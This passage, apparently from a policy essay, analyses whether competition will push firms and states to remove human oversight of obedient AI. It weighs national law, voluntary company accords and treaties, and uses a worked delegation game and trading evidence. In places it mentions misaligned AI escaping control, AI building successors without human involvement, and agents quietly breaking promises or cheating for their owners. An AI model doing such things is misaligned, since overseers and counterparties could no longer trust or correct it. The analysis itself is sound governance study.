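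Advice from obedient AI would be cheap and would answer the objection about speed, but it only helps people who do not already know what is happening. The hockey players knew that a stick could injure them and still played without helmets. Governments have had detailed reports on climate change for decades and have done less than recommended. A board with perfect advice could still have to choose between losing control and losing its customers.

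### Whether handing over is a loss

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He thinks it will become reasonable to see human decision-making as a source of inefficiency, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He would want strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned before handing decisions over, but with that evidence, he thinks refusing could be "a grave mistake".

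Davidson sees no competitive pressure on owners to give up their property. An owner can let AI systems earn as much as possible without supervising them, and collect the profits. Wages would disappear, but people would still receive the income from capital. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The people who run the leading states and AI companies should be able to cooperate, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and have AI to help them negotiate. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

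If he is right, a rule that keeps humans in decisions could do serious harm. Suppose a treaty required a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system makes, and the doctors overruled correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones. Patients would die because of the treaty. Its supporters would have to show that human approval protects something important enough to justify those deaths, or limit the rule to decisions where it does.

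Davidson's argument depends on more than obedience, however. The AI he describes has better motives than people do, whereas an obedient system acts on its principal's motives. A selfish board that delegates to such a system becomes more competent but no less selfish. Competition may also force principals to hand over control before the evidence Davidson wants is available. One of Greenblatt's critics expected good evidence of alignment to be so costly that companies that skipped it would win.

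Davidson tried to build the best case against his view. Companies might know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers like it more. Governments might prefer systems that justify their rivalry. One country's AI might need to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep an agreement, and the other country might refuse for fear of leaks. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought the danger was smaller than that of misaligned AI or a human seizure of power. He also thinks that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, though in Critch's story of two cultures they notice too late.

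### People whose cooperation is no longer needed

Greenblatt and Davidson argue that *some* people will remain in control. Greenblatt said the typical person should not find this reassuring, and Davidson considers extreme concentration of power a serious risk. How everyone else fares depends on what reason the people in control have to treat them well. One hope is that people and AI will keep needing each other. Mohseni (2026) tests that hope with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

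In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people receive a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so they can reach the same payoff with a share of 1/*s*. For example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

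The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most what their cooperation adds, which is a share 1 − θ of the resources. Both sides can gain from a deal only if this is more than people need and more than it takes to keep their labour and institutions going. The AI's capability itself does not affect this condition. An AI that is 80% independent can offer up to a fifth of the resources, which leaves room for a deal if people need a tenth. At 95% it can offer only a twentieth, and no deal leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

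Even where a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, and that can be less than people had before AI, for instance if the AI can outbid them for land and energy. People can also gain leverage by threatening to inflict losses on the AI, but Mohseni assumes that these losses shrink relative to what the AI can produce.

The paper's model covers AI with goals of its own and AI that remains a tool. When AI is a tool, everyone else bargains with the people who control it, and the number that measured the AI's care for humans measures the controllers' care for everyone else. People have leverage only if they supply something the controllers cannot buy elsewhere. Workers who can replace one another compete until they get no more than they would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small elite that controls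 computing stays better off than before AI until AI is almost independent, while the rest of the population has to rely on goodwill much earlier.

Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that independence and bargaining power rise with capability. The result that people would need almost perfect care from the stronger side also requires that side to have goals that can always use more resources. Many owners do not have such goals, and in an economy thousands of times larger, they could support everyone else at little cost to themselves. Mohseni also accepts that people lose nothing if the stronger side can get what it wants without taking what they have.

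Competition makes generosity harder to sustain. In another of the paper's results, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that share with people survive only if the expected penalty for keeping everything is at least as large as the share given away. If the same holds for owners, a state that gives away 10% of its resources survives only if rivals that give nothing face an expected loss of at least 10%, such as a 50% chance of losing a fifth. Without that penalty, the state's growth rate would be 10% lower than its rivals', and by the time they had grown 10,000-fold, it would have about 40% of its original share.

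This argument for binding rules does not need Claim B, because most of the people the rules would protect are not principals. But it also raises a problem for such rules. Mohseni notes that a law protecting people who have no leverage left works only if its enforcer cares about them. The enforcers of a treaty on delegation would include the states with the most capable AI, which may be the states that need their citizens least.

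## The case for national law, market discipline and voluntary commitments

Some people accept that competition weakens human oversight but see no need for a treaty. They expect customers, courts and national regulators to protect the oversight worth having, and AI companies to agree on some limits among themselves. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades, and think people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies.

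### Control without approving everything

Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of Claim A. They write that if a human has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so either the human becomes a rubber stamp or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". But they consider approval of every action an extreme form of oversight. A firm can also audit its AI, monitor it and call in a person when something unusual happens, limit what it can access, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a safety threshold.

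The board that kept losing deals while it discussed them could use most of these. It might let its system sign any contract below $1 million, stop the system once it has signed $20 million of contracts in a week, and have an auditor read a sample every month. Oversight would then take almost no time per contract, instead of days. The directors would still have to resist raising the limits each time a competitor raised its own.

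Narayanan and Kapoor expect self-interest to help discourage firms from giving up too much control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that letting AI do whole jobs is risky. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They also think that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that where one does, as in a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

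Their main evidence about competition comes from self-driving cars. They describe Waymo as cautious, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as lax. Waymo came out ahead, Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. The two authors believe safety helped cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the case supports regulation as much as market discipline. It is also weak evidence that markets protect human decisions, because the most successful company, Waymo, runs cars with nobody at the wheel.

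The same priority appears in the more recent paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They value institutions as a source of stability and want to reform them. They also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers or banning legal advice from AI. Both examples involve keeping a person in a decision, so the paper offers little support for protecting human judgement even where a machine does better.

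Slow organisations also restrain AI only while their competitors are equally slow. If one company stops waiting for its directors, it removes one of the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and its rivals have a reason to do the same.

### When AI rarely fails its owner

Market discipline gives a firm a reason to keep a person involved in decisions, because mistakes can lose it money or customers, or lead to a lawsuit. This reason weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

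Suppose a mistaken contract costs a firm $100,000 and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes. If the AI system gets one contract in 1,000 wrong, review saves an average of $50 per contract, which may be enough to pay for the reviewer. If the system gets one in 100,000 wrong, review saves 50 cents. A reviewer who also rejects some good contracts could easily cost the firm more than that.

Obedient systems will still make some mistakes because of bad data or foolish instructions, and some of those mistakes could be enormous. With the same error rate of one in 100,000, reviewing a decision that could lose $1 billion is worth $5,000. Market discipline should therefore preserve human review of a few large decisions, such as closing a plant, for much longer than review of routine ones. But this holds only if the firm pays for the damage, and a bankrupt firm cannot pay more than it owns. Narayanan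 and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so large that its failure would bring down much of society.

Liability can even lead organisations to remove humans from decisions. If a hospital's AI misses fewer tumours than its radiologists, a patient harmed when a radiologist overruled it has a good reason to sue. The hospital's lawyers might then advise it to stop letting radiologists overrule the system. That would reduce injuries, as liability law is meant to, but radiologists would no longer have the final say.

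The harm in Claim B may also not look like an accident. If directors gradually stop understanding their company, nobody has been injured and there may be no one to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar weakness in social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They think market forces arguably failed there and regulators were slow, partly because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than car crashes are. A gradual loss of control seems closer to the social media case.

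*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, objects that careful organisations do not set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. This suggests that a hospital's official caution may have little effect on what its staff do, although a doctor who asks for a second opinion has not delegated the decision. The group also argues that the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armed forces, the last of which have no customers who can switch to a safer competitor.

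### Rules for everyone in a market

National law can hold all the firms in one country to the same rule, as the league did with hockey players. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. Companies could leave customers and workers to bear the cost of accidents because outsiders found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was. Narayanan and Kapoor say these races ended when regulation made the companies bear that cost. They expect AI races to be industry-specific too, and want rules written for each industry.

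How far national law protects human decisions depends on its form. Liability makes a firm pay for harm but lets it choose how to avoid harm, so it protects a human reviewer's role only if the reviewer is useful for that purpose. Licensing can reserve a decision for a qualified person however good the machine is, as when only a doctor may prescribe a drug. Sector rules can require audits or an emergency stop. If a rule covers everyone who sells in the country, including foreign firms, none of them can win customers there by breaking it, and a large market's rules may spread abroad.

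This works better for products than for management. A country can require a doctor's signature on every prescription filled there. It has much less control over a foreign shoe manufacturer run by an AI without human approval, because the shoes look the same either way. If the country's own shoemakers had to involve directors in decisions and this slowed them down, they would lose sales at home and abroad. Before banning the foreign shoes, the government would need to learn how the foreign company makes its decisions. That would require the other country's cooperation, which a treaty could provide.

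Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect a race between countries, because accidents mostly happen where people use the AI, so a government that regulates badly harms its own citizens. They compare this to nuclear power. Countries never raced to build nuclear power as they did nuclear weapons, and many restrained it because the danger was local. They accept that a great power might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI.

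The comparison is less reassuring if AI is reliable. A state that let its companies delegate freely would then suffer few accidents, so it would face little of the local harm that discouraged careless nuclear power, and its exporters would gain from faster decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover military rivalry, where a treaty's supporters expect the most pressure. They do say that international cooperation must play an important role.

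The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes two simultaneous races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. American law could slow the race among American companies but could not bind China, and the newspaper notes that Washington has so far chosen not to regulate the companies' race. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, no major jurisdiction has banned research on general AI, either because the threat does not seem immediate or because governments fear the research would move elsewhere. A government that fears losing research might be equally reluctant to drive away highly automated companies.

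### Promises by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's official term for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page pact has "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators are to check each company's work, and its board is to supervise it independently. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

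The accord followed a series of AI safety failures, and its measures concern how developers control their own models. Its board oversight measure means that directors oversee a developer's safety work, not that a bank's directors must approve what the bank's AI does. According to Basu, on the day of the signing OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. A company could keep every promise in the accord while selling products that let customers remove people from decision-making.

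The accord could still test whether voluntary restraint works. If the companies let outsiders examine them properly and unwelcome findings become public, it will be harder to argue that such promises are worthless. The text also leaves room for future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

OpenAI has since made a more ambitious proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase. The proposal also applies to obedient AI. Altman and Brockman warn that even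 with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Such a limit would help human oversight indirectly, because a director has a better chance of judging a proposal if the system that wrote it is not far cleverer than she is. But firms also delegate to save time and money. A system no smarter than an average purchasing manager can work all night, and a company can run a thousand copies of it. Competition could therefore push people out of most decisions even if no AI reached the limit.

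Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day OpenAI published its proposal. Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks that AI companies are in an assurance game, since two fierce rivals called for restraint on the same day and one of them accepted a delay. But one was writing about limiting how capable AI becomes and the other about limiting how fast it develops, and neither limit would require a person to make a company's decisions.

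One voluntary measure comes closer to protecting human decisions. According to Landymore, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei is worried about AI that builds more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. The pause gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor.

The pause is also a rare case in which the burden of oversight can be quantified. If it lengthens the interval between models by the full 14 days, a company that would otherwise finish a model every six months slows down by about 7%, and one that would finish a model every two months slows down by about 19%. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because other work can continue during the pause. But a fixed pause slows a company proportionally more as development speeds up, which is also when the company will be most tempted to drop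 it.

### Objections to a treaty as such

Even someone who finds these alternatives inadequate may think a treaty would be worse. A common objection is that binding rules restrain honest states and reward those that cheat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and expect any attempt to stop its spread to face "constant erosion". Their argument is about keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, whereas an oversight rule would let everyone have the technology but restrict how they use it. Cheating on such a rule might be even easier, since an army could remove the human overseer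 without acquiring anything new.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that an honest state is at the same disadvantage without one, because its rivals then remove human oversight openly. A treaty makes things worse only if it persuades that state to keep oversight it would otherwise drop, and its rivals' cheating goes unnoticed. Arms treaties often reduce this danger by letting parties withdraw, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does on three months' notice. Supporters can also propose narrower measures. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because they are too useful to armed forces, but he supports more limited steps such as circuit breakers.

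Another objection is that a treaty could protect bad human decisions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the military version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thought that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Robots do not need to shoot first to save themselves, do not act out of anger or fear, and can quickly combine information from many sensors. They could also report crimes by the soldiers around them. The United States has made a similar case at the United Nations talks in Geneva. If Arkin is right, a rule that keeps soldiers in control of every shot will lead to more civilian deaths.

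Supporters can accept that a robot might choose individual targets better and still fear that two automated armies would escalate a conflict faster than anyone could intervene. They can also point out that Arkin's robot does more than obey, because his design includes an "ethical governor", a component meant to block unlawful attacks. A commander planning a massacre would presumably order weapons without one, whereas human soldiers can always refuse. Neither reply refutes Arkin's point where the machine is demonstrably better and escalation is unlikely, as with a system that shoots down incoming missiles, so a sensible treaty would have to allow for such cases.

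In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban, at least until people agreed on definitions and learned whether the technology could bring humanitarian benefits. His concern about definitions applies to treaties in general. Just Security discusses the Collingridge dilemma, that a new technology is easy to control at first, when its harms are hard to predict, but hard to control by the time they are clear. A treaty written today might require a person to approve each action, and so preserve the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Changing it later would need the consent of states that might by then benefit from the old wording.

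The usual reply is that a treaty can define what it prohibits by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for prohibited purposes, including those invented after states signed it in 1993. A treaty on oversight could similarly require that a person be able to understand and stop a decision, without specifying how. Such a rule would go out of date less quickly, but it would also make it easier for states to claim that they already comply. If states wait, leaders may recognise the danger only after they have lost the power to act, as in Critch's story of two cultures.

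Finally, whoever enforces the rule could abuse that power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments trying to contain AI would need to license new models and control what researchers share, and would keep seeking more controls. They note that the US government restricted encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, before court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. Checking human oversight could also be intrusive, because an inspector would need to see how a company or an army reaches its decisions.

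Treaty supporters can answer that international inspectors usually report violations and leave punishment to states. A national oversight law would also need inspectors, and no foreign government would be watching them. A government whose soldiers and officials are obedient machines may be more dangerous than any inspectorate, because none of them will refuse an unlawful order. The danger of unquestioning obedience is a good argument for rules on armies and police, but a much weaker one for rules on ordinary business contracts, where giving a state access to every company's deliberations could do more harm than the delegation it was meant to prevent.

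## A worked game of competitive delegation

Claim B is that principals who delegate end up worse off than if all of them had kept humans in the loop. Arguments about it so far have relied on stories and guesses about how burdensome oversight is. A small game with invented numbers shows which quantities matter and how large they have to be for the claim to hold, though it cannot settle whether the claim is true.

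Two rival companies each decide whether to keep a person approving their decisions or to delegate those decisions to AI. A company that delegates gains 1 because its decisions become faster and cheaper. If its rival keeps human approval, the delegating company also gains a lead worth 3, and the rival loses 3. Each company that delegates also harms itself by 2 and its rival by 2, and it loses *r*, the average damage from its AI's failures.

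| | B keeps humans | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 − *r* |
| **A delegates** | 2 − *r*, −5 | −3 − *r*, −3 − *r* |

Company A's result comes first in each cell. A company that delegates alone gets 1 + 3 − 2 − *r*, while its rival loses 3 by falling behind and 2 from the harm. If both delegate, neither has a lead, and each gets 1 − 4 − *r*.

A company that switches from human approval to delegation changes its own result by 2 − *r*, whatever its rival does. With unreliable AI and *r* = 3, switching lowers a company's result by 1, so both companies keep human approval and get 0. With obedient AI that never fails its owner, *r* = 0. Each company then gets 0 if neither delegates and −3 if both do. If only one delegates, it gets 2 and its rival gets −5. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains 2 by switching, but both end up at −3 when they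 both delegate.

### When AI stops failing its owner

The harm of 2 already existed when AI was unreliable, but each company then kept people in its decisions to protect itself, which happened to protect its rival too. Obedient AI removes that private reason for caution, which may be strong today. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and users.

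*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this private decision for a single principal with no rivals. It proves that trusting an AI system with every kind of decision is rational only if the system's values nearly match the principal's and the principal defers to the system's beliefs. For particular kinds of decision, a system with different aims can still be worth using if it is accurate enough or can do things the principal cannot.

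Obedience alone does not bring *r* to zero, since an obedient system can still be wrong about the world. But in the game, both companies delegate once *r* falls below 2. At *r* = 1.5, they get −4.5 each, which is worse than the −3 they get when *r* is zero. The most damaging AI in this game is therefore one just reliable enough for both companies to delegate to it. Making it more reliable after that reduces their losses but never gets them back to 0.

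Models of the race to build advanced AI have a similar feature. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes two sides that would each like to build superintelligence first but might lose control of it and kill everyone. If that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make the race an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The post presents this as good news for an agreement. But with obedient AI, the chance of losing control is close to zero, so the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again and an agreement is harder to reach.

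In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two games. They compare what a country expects to gain by rushing with the harm that rushing does to everyone. That harm also includes misuse of AI and instability between great powers, and obedient AI would remove neither.

### Smaller harms and smaller leads

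With obedient AI, changing one number can change the kind of game.

| Harm from each delegator | Value of a lead | If one delegates | If both delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 and −5 | −3 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.75 and −3.25 | 0.5 each | Both gain by delegating |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 and −5 | −3 each | Assurance game |

If each delegator causes a harm of 0.25 to both companies, both gain 0.5 by delegating and no rule is needed. Claim B becomes true once the harm from each delegator exceeds 0.5, because the two harms then outweigh the efficiency gain of 1. If the harm exceeds 4, a company would lose more than it gained by delegating, so it would hold back without any rule.

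The value of the lead doesn't affect whether Claim B is true, because the lead disappears when both companies delegate. Fierce competition is therefore evidence for Claim A, that principals have to remove humans, but not for Claim B. High oversight costs similarly complicate the case for the treaty. If keeping people in decisions slows growth as much as in the worst cases calculated earlier, delegation is more tempting, but it also brings a larger efficiency gain, so the harm must be larger before the companies regret it.

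More competitors make B easier to satisfy. If ten companies delegate and each harms all ten, a harm of just over 0.1 from each is enough to leave everyone worse off. But when a company decides whether to delegate, it counts only the roughly 0.1 of harm it does to itself.

In the last row of the table, a lead is worth only 0.5, but falling behind still means a loss of 3. A supplier with full order books might be in this position, because working faster would win it little new business, while working slower could lose it existing contracts. Delegating alone would leave the company 0.5 worse off, so it prefers to keep humans as long as its rival does. If it expects the rival to delegate, it will delegate too, because −3 is better than −5. It should keep humans if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too. Published procedures and visits from each other's auditors might create that much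 trust without any penalty.

### What the harm could be

Nobody has measured the harm, and people disagree about every form it might take. One possibility is an accident between fast systems, such as two automated forces escalating a false alarm before anyone can intervene. Abraham and colleagues note that even well-intentioned AI systems may interact unpredictably with other technologies. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate that much. The circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could also reduce the harm without returning ordinary decisions to people.

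Another possibility is that the public loses leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Greenblatt expects people to avoid this by asking AI for advice. Even if it happens, it gives Claim B little support, because the harm falls on citizens, who are not players in the game. A board does not necessarily lose anything when citizens lose leverage, and may even gain from weaker regulation.

Companies could also lose skills. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, warns that people who accept AI's output without checking it can suffer "cognitive atrophy" until they can no longer judge its quality. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will have jobs controlling AI, which would keep some of these skills in use. Losing the rest would matter less if Davidson is right about how good an aligned AI's decisions could be.

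If only the company that delegates loses skill, the loss works like *r* and gives that company a reason to be careful. The loss becomes a shared harm when so few people train for a job that even companies that want human reviewers cannot hire them.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model another harm, the loss of customers. The AI in their model works as intended, but the workers it replaces have less money to spend. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while every firm in the industry shares the lost sales. In one example with many competing firms, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. The firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

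By the paper's profit formula, firms in this example earn exactly what they would have earned if they had all kept their workers, which is the comparison in Claim B. They would have preferred to automate less, but Claim B would be true for them only if the loss of spending were larger. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the harm becomes a benefit and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of income.

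Human oversight would do little about lost customers. A company that dismisses a thousand clerks and keeps one director to approve the AI's decisions reduces consumer spending almost as much as one that keeps nobody. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task. A rule that protected jobs might also prevent the harm in one case from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory. In it, two rival AI companies automate their clients' work as fast as they can, and the job losses lead to unrest and a high risk of emergency bans.

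### Penalties, patience and detection

In the original game with obedient AI, a company gains 2 by delegating, whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 2 would keep humans in both companies' decisions. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed 10. If they catch one in fifty, it has to exceed 100, which is twenty times the worst loss in the game and might be more than a company could pay.

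*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives another reason to support private liability. In its model of the AI race, a disaster strikes both sides whoever causes it. A side that expects its rival to go ahead therefore cannot avoid the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. The same is true in the delegation game if a single delegator is enough to cause the entire harm. A company whose rival already delegates then gains 4 by delegating too, however large the harm is.

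Liability gives each side its own reason for caution again, because it falls only on whoever deploys the AI. Tan also proposes sharing the winner's prize. In the delegation game, a company that had to give its rival more than 2 of its lead of 3 would have no reason to delegate.

Penalties and transfers need someone to impose them, but companies that compete round after round can punish each other's delegation by delegating too. If both keep humans until one sees the other delegate, and both then delegate for good, a cheater gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in every later round. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. A company gains nothing by cheating if 2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 0.4.

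Most companies can easily meet that condition. A company that cares equally about present and future payoffs would meet it even if it thought each round had a 60% chance of being the last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among firms would be self-enforcing, but the firms in their model choose only once.

Restraint is much harder to sustain if cheating is difficult to see. A cheater that goes unnoticed for five rounds collects a payoff of 2 in each of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then requires δ⁵ ≥ 0.4, or a discount factor of at least 0.83. If cheating goes unnoticed for twenty rounds, the discount factor has to be at least about 0.96. The victim would notice it was losing business, but could not tell whether its rival had dropped human approval or just had a better product.

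Punishment has to begin while the future still counts for at least 40% as much as the present. Two companies that expect to compete for decades can wait a year or two for an inspector's report, but two armies in a war that may be over in weeks can't wait that long. Abraham and colleagues also find that the threat of permanent retaliation can hold back countries in an AI race, and they stress that it works only if each country can detect what the others are doing.

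Tan warns that verification slows an AI race during development but can make its final stage less stable. Delegation usually has no final stage, so this risk may matter less for an oversight rule, except when a war seems close.

Neither the penalty condition nor the repetition condition depends on whether an agreement is legally binding. International law helps only if it makes detection more likely or faster, or increases the penalty. A treaty without inspections might do very little, whereas rivals who could read each other's approval records might keep a non-binding agreement for years. Verification therefore matters more than legal form in this game, which weakens Claim C, that only binding international rules can keep humans in decisions. Supporters of a treaty can still argue that rivals will open such records only under a binding agreement. A two-player game cannot test that claim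 about how states behave, or show how many states would join.

### What other models assume

Hila's model is the closest to this game. Its players are people who use AI and either check the AI's output when necessary or accept it to save time. Hila gives them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by skipping the checks while others keep checking. Careful users fall behind and start to delegate too, until errors spread and fewer people can catch them.

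Hila assumes this ranking of payoffs and offers no data for it. The paper's formula for user lock-in also gives each user an extra benefit for doing what most others do, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. Hila thinks a minority may keep checking, small groups can agree on standards by talking, and audits and penalties can change the incentives in larger groups. Employers and professional bodies could introduce many of these measures without a treaty. Part of the harm would also shrink as AI made fewer errors, although the loss of skill might get worse.

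*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary scheme. A matchmaker helps competing AI laboratories share computing power, data and discoveries. For each deal, it charges a fee equal to the expected damage from speeding the laboratories up, and it spends the money on alignment research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing people for the harm they do to others.

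A laboratory could avoid the fee by dealing with its partner directly, but the matchmaker would then exclude it from later deals. If going direct saves the laboratory 1 and each later round of deals is worth 4, it will keep paying the fee as long as its discount factor is above 0.2. As in the delegation game, the threat of exclusion works only if the matchmaker finds out about direct deals. The scheme also backfires if too much of the research money ends up making AI more capable instead of safer, and Kapelko shows that arranging more deals would not fix this.

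The only shared damage in Kapelko's model comes from misaligned AI, so with obedient AI the fee would be zero. Kapelko expects that deploying first would no longer bring a strategic advantage by then. But the formulas from Tan imply that safer AI makes rivals willing to deploy sooner. If the winner takes everything, rivals start to race once the prize reaches the cost of the investment divided by the chance of safe deployment. Raising that chance from 50% to 100% halves the prize needed to start a race. This is harmless if misalignment was the only danger, but if delegation does other kinds of harm, safer AI makes that harm happen sooner.

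In some of the experiments that Han and colleagues review, however, delegation made people more cooperative. In one kind of experiment, players had to reach a target together or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when the players chose or programmed an artificial agent to act for them. Han and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because players who have handed over their moves cannot change course in response to what someone else has just done. In another experiment, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person.

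The target experiments bear on the size of the harm but not on whether competition removes humans, because nobody in them could gain a lead over a slower rival by delegating. If companies told their systems to hold back as long as others did, the systems might avoid many of the collisions that make delegation harmful. In the game, reducing the harm from 2 to below 0.5 would make Claim B false.

Individual players' gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would prefer to play for themselves. In other studies, people exploited artificial partners that they expected to cooperate. Delegation also made people more likely to cheat, and they preferred agents that let them do so without explicitly ordering it. An obedient system would keep or quietly break its owner's promise as instructed, so a rival would need to see the instructions before relying on the promise.

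## Evidence from business

Trading firms began leaving decisions to software early enough for economists to measure the competition that followed. Trading programs mostly do what their owners intend, so markets are a fair test of Claim A, that competition removes humans even where the machines obey. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. Trading in shares, futures and currencies is now almost entirely electronic.

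### Trading in millionths of a second

Suppose a firm in London offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news from Chicago then raises the share's value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the two pence, even if every firm saw the news at the same moment. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, and it rewards a firm for being slightly faster than its rivals, however fast they all are.

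Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares, a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund. When the price of one moves, a trader can profit by dealing in the other before its price catches up. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, these opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but they stayed just as profitable. Firms had become much faster and still had as much reason as before to increase their speed.

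People were already too slow to compete when the study period began, and the later race was between machines. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a signal, so most of the opportunities in 2005 had gone before anyone could have approved a trade.

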